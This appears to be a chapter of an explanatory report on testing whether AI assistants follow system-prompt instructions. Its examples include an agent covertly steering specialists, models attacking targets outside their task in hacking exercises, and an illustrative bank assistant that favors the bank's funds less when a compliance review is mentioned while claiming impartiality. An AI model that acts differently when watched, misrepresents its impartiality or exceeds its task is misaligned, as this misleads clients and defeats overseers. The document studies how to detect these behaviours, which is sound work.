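These figures measure what the specialists did with the agent's advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the model followed its prompt. A specialist might have followed a weak recommendation or ignored a strong one. But the coin flips probably would not have affected the specialists' choices so strongly unless the agent had usually argued for the option it was given.

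The agent argued openly for its preference, but the specialists couldn't see that an instruction had produced it. The influence was less hidden than the silent change in the example of the bank's fund commissions, but a single conversation would still look like reasonable advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues could measure the influence because they had assigned the preferences at random.

The specialists' accounts wouldn't have helped a supervisor much. When they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

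The four preferences about method also predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The agent also had a separate random preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was smaller and less certain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). The 82 percent comes from an exploratory analysis of only 50 people, so it may not replicate. If it does, a bank that searches its system prompt for lines about its own funds could miss the line that most affects the recommendations. An instruction to judge risk by the past three years of returns doesn't mention any fund, but it would favor the bank's funds if their returns had been steady over that period.

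KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, notes that the task was fairly neutral and low-stakes, and suggests that people may be harder to influence when the outcome matters to them. That seems likely when a client's life savings are at stake. But the bank's clients would also know much less about portfolios than these specialists knew about statistics.

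### What instruction-following benchmarks score

Developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model follows instructions, but some of the best-known benchmarks mainly score format. IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, sets requirements such as a minimum number of words or a keyword that appears three times. A program can check these without judging the content, which makes the scores reliable but narrow. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested conflicting instructions by putting one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message. Six leading models of that time did not reliably prioritize the system prompt.

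A model that ignores a rule about capital letters might also ignore a rule about the bank's funds, so a poor score on such a benchmark is a warning. A good score is less informative, because the assistant could meet every length limit and still favor the bank's products. Formatting checks don't record which fund it recommends.

Tests that score decisions give less reason to trust that a model follows its instructions. Mahajan and colleagues' system prompt told models to act on a ranking of values, but it made many of them less consistent with that ranking. The 100 hacking exercises also test a decision, because each one tells the model which target it may attack. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it stopped short.

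| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
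| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Someone who only counts decisions can therefore mistake inability for obedience. Opus 4.8's 8 percent may similarly be too low, because it often ran out of context before the exercise ended.

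GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because the model's output correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The model may have attacked because nobody appeared to be at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside the task, regardless of whether the model treated the tools as real. I think they are right about instruction following, but that leaves open how often the model would attack a real person.

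All eight models worked on hacking tasks with their cybersecurity safeguards off, so the bank can't apply the percentages to investment advice. It has to test its own instruction on investment questions.

### A worked check of one instruction

The bank first needs to define "favor". It could have the assistant choose between two invented funds, one labeled as the bank's and the other as an outside company's, and swap the labels in half the runs. The bank's fund is then no better than the other on average, so an adviser who ignored ownership would recommend it half the time. The bank would code each answer by the fund it finally recommends.

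The bank runs four conditions with 1,000 answers each. One condition uses a placebo line about the bank's branches. In half the runs of each condition, the client's message ends with "The bank's compliance team will review this answer." A second label records whether the answer claims to be impartial. The counts below are invented.

| Line in the system prompt | Bank's fund, review mentioned (of 500) | Bank's fund, review not mentioned (of 500) | Claims to be impartial (of 1,000) |
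|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 311 | 210 |
| "Do not describe our own branches." | 304 | 306 | 205 |
| "Do not favor our own products." | 225 | 285 | 930 |
| "Favor our own products." | 436 | 444 | 198 |

Without an instruction, the assistant recommends the bank's fund 62 percent of the time, so there is some favoritism to remove. With the placebo, the rate is 61 percent. With the real instruction, the assistant recommends the fund 510 times in 1,000 overall, or 51 percent, which is 10 points below the placebo (95 percent confidence interval about 6 to 14 points). From these overall rates alone, the bank would conclude that the instruction works almost perfectly.

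The two halves of the runs don't support that conclusion. The assistant recommends the bank's fund 45 percent of the time when the message mentions a review, slightly less often than an impartial adviser would, and 57 percent of the time when it doesn't. The average is close to 50 only because these two biases nearly cancel.

The sentence about the review might make the assistant more careful even without the instruction, so the bank has to make the same comparison under the placebo. There, the runs that mention a review differ from those that don't by only 0.4 points. The instruction therefore lowers recommendations of the bank's fund by 11.6 points more when the message mentions a review, with an interval of about 3 to 20 points. Ordinary clients don't mention the compliance team, so the bank should judge the instruction by the runs without that sentence. In those runs, the instruction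 lowers the rate from 61.2 to 57 percent, but the interval for that drop is about −2 to +10 points, so the bank can't be confident that the instruction does anything for ordinary clients.

Someone who looked only at the last column would have missed this problem. With the instruction, the model claims to be impartial in 930 of 1,000 answers, up from 205. At most 500 of those claims can come from answers with a mention of review. At least 430 of the 500 answers without one must therefore make the claim too, even though 285 of those 500 recommend the bank's fund. A supervisor who sampled a few answers would mostly read sincere-sounding assurances.

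The opposite instruction raises recommendations of the bank's fund to 88 percent, which shows that the model can identify the bank's fund and change its choice accordingly. The bank therefore can't attribute the 57 percent to a failure to process the labels. If the opposite instruction had also left the rate near 61 percent, the bank would have had to suspect the test itself.

It also shows that a client could learn little from the text. Claims of impartiality fall only from 210 to 198, while the recommendations move 26 points toward the bank. If someone in the sales department had added that line, a check on the wording of the answers would probably have missed it.

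The intervals are valid only if the answers are independent, and they cover only these particular lines. The bank should repeat the test with several versions of each line, for the same reasons as with personas, and with different ways of mentioning a review. It should also include some cases in which the bank's fund is better for the client, because a model could pass the first test by avoiding the bank's products altogether, even when they are the better choice.

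If the 57 percent holds up, the bank could rewrite the instruction, but it could also remove the ownership labels before the model sees the list of funds. Without the labels, the model could favor the bank's products only if it recognized them by name or description. Where software can enforce a rule, the bank doesn't have to rely on the model to follow it. UK AISI similarly concludes from its incident that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

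### What outsiders can find out

A client of the bank can't see or change the system prompt, but she can send the assistant invented profiles, swap the ownership labels herself and count how often it recommends the bank's funds. She would need about 400 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rate of 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for an impartial adviser. A consumer group or a regulator could easily collect that many, though it is a lot for one person. The count would show that the assistant favors the bank's funds, but because the client can't run the assistant without its prompt, she couldn't tell whether the cause was an instruction, the model's training or something in her question.

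The bank is an outside customer of the company that makes the model, but it writes the system prompt, so it can run all four conditions with ordinary paid access. It can also test specific hints of supervision, such as the sentence about the compliance team. But the model may respond to hints that nobody at the bank has thought of. For example, questions from invented clients may look artificial because they use round sums and have no spelling mistakes. Replaying real questions from past clients, with their consent and without their names, would make a test harder to recognize.

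The model's written reasoning can help where the company provides it. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they tested, and they call it crucial to understanding the incident. They also warn that it comes from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how to verify it. In a separate incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model justified it with invalid reasoning. The reasoning may also omit the relevant step, a risk raised by Google's training run. Favoritism in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence against one.

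Probes and steering require access to the activations, so only the company that makes the model, someone working with it, or a bank that runs an open model can use them. They could help test whether the model still reacts to signs of a test when the message doesn't mention a review, which the bank's check leaves unresolved. The company could repeat those 500 runs while suppressing the model's representation of being tested, and then again with control directions of the same size. If recommendations of the bank's fund rose from 57 to, say, 70 percent in the suppressed runs and stayed at 57 in the controls, the bank's own test probably understated how much the assistant favors the bank's products with real clients.
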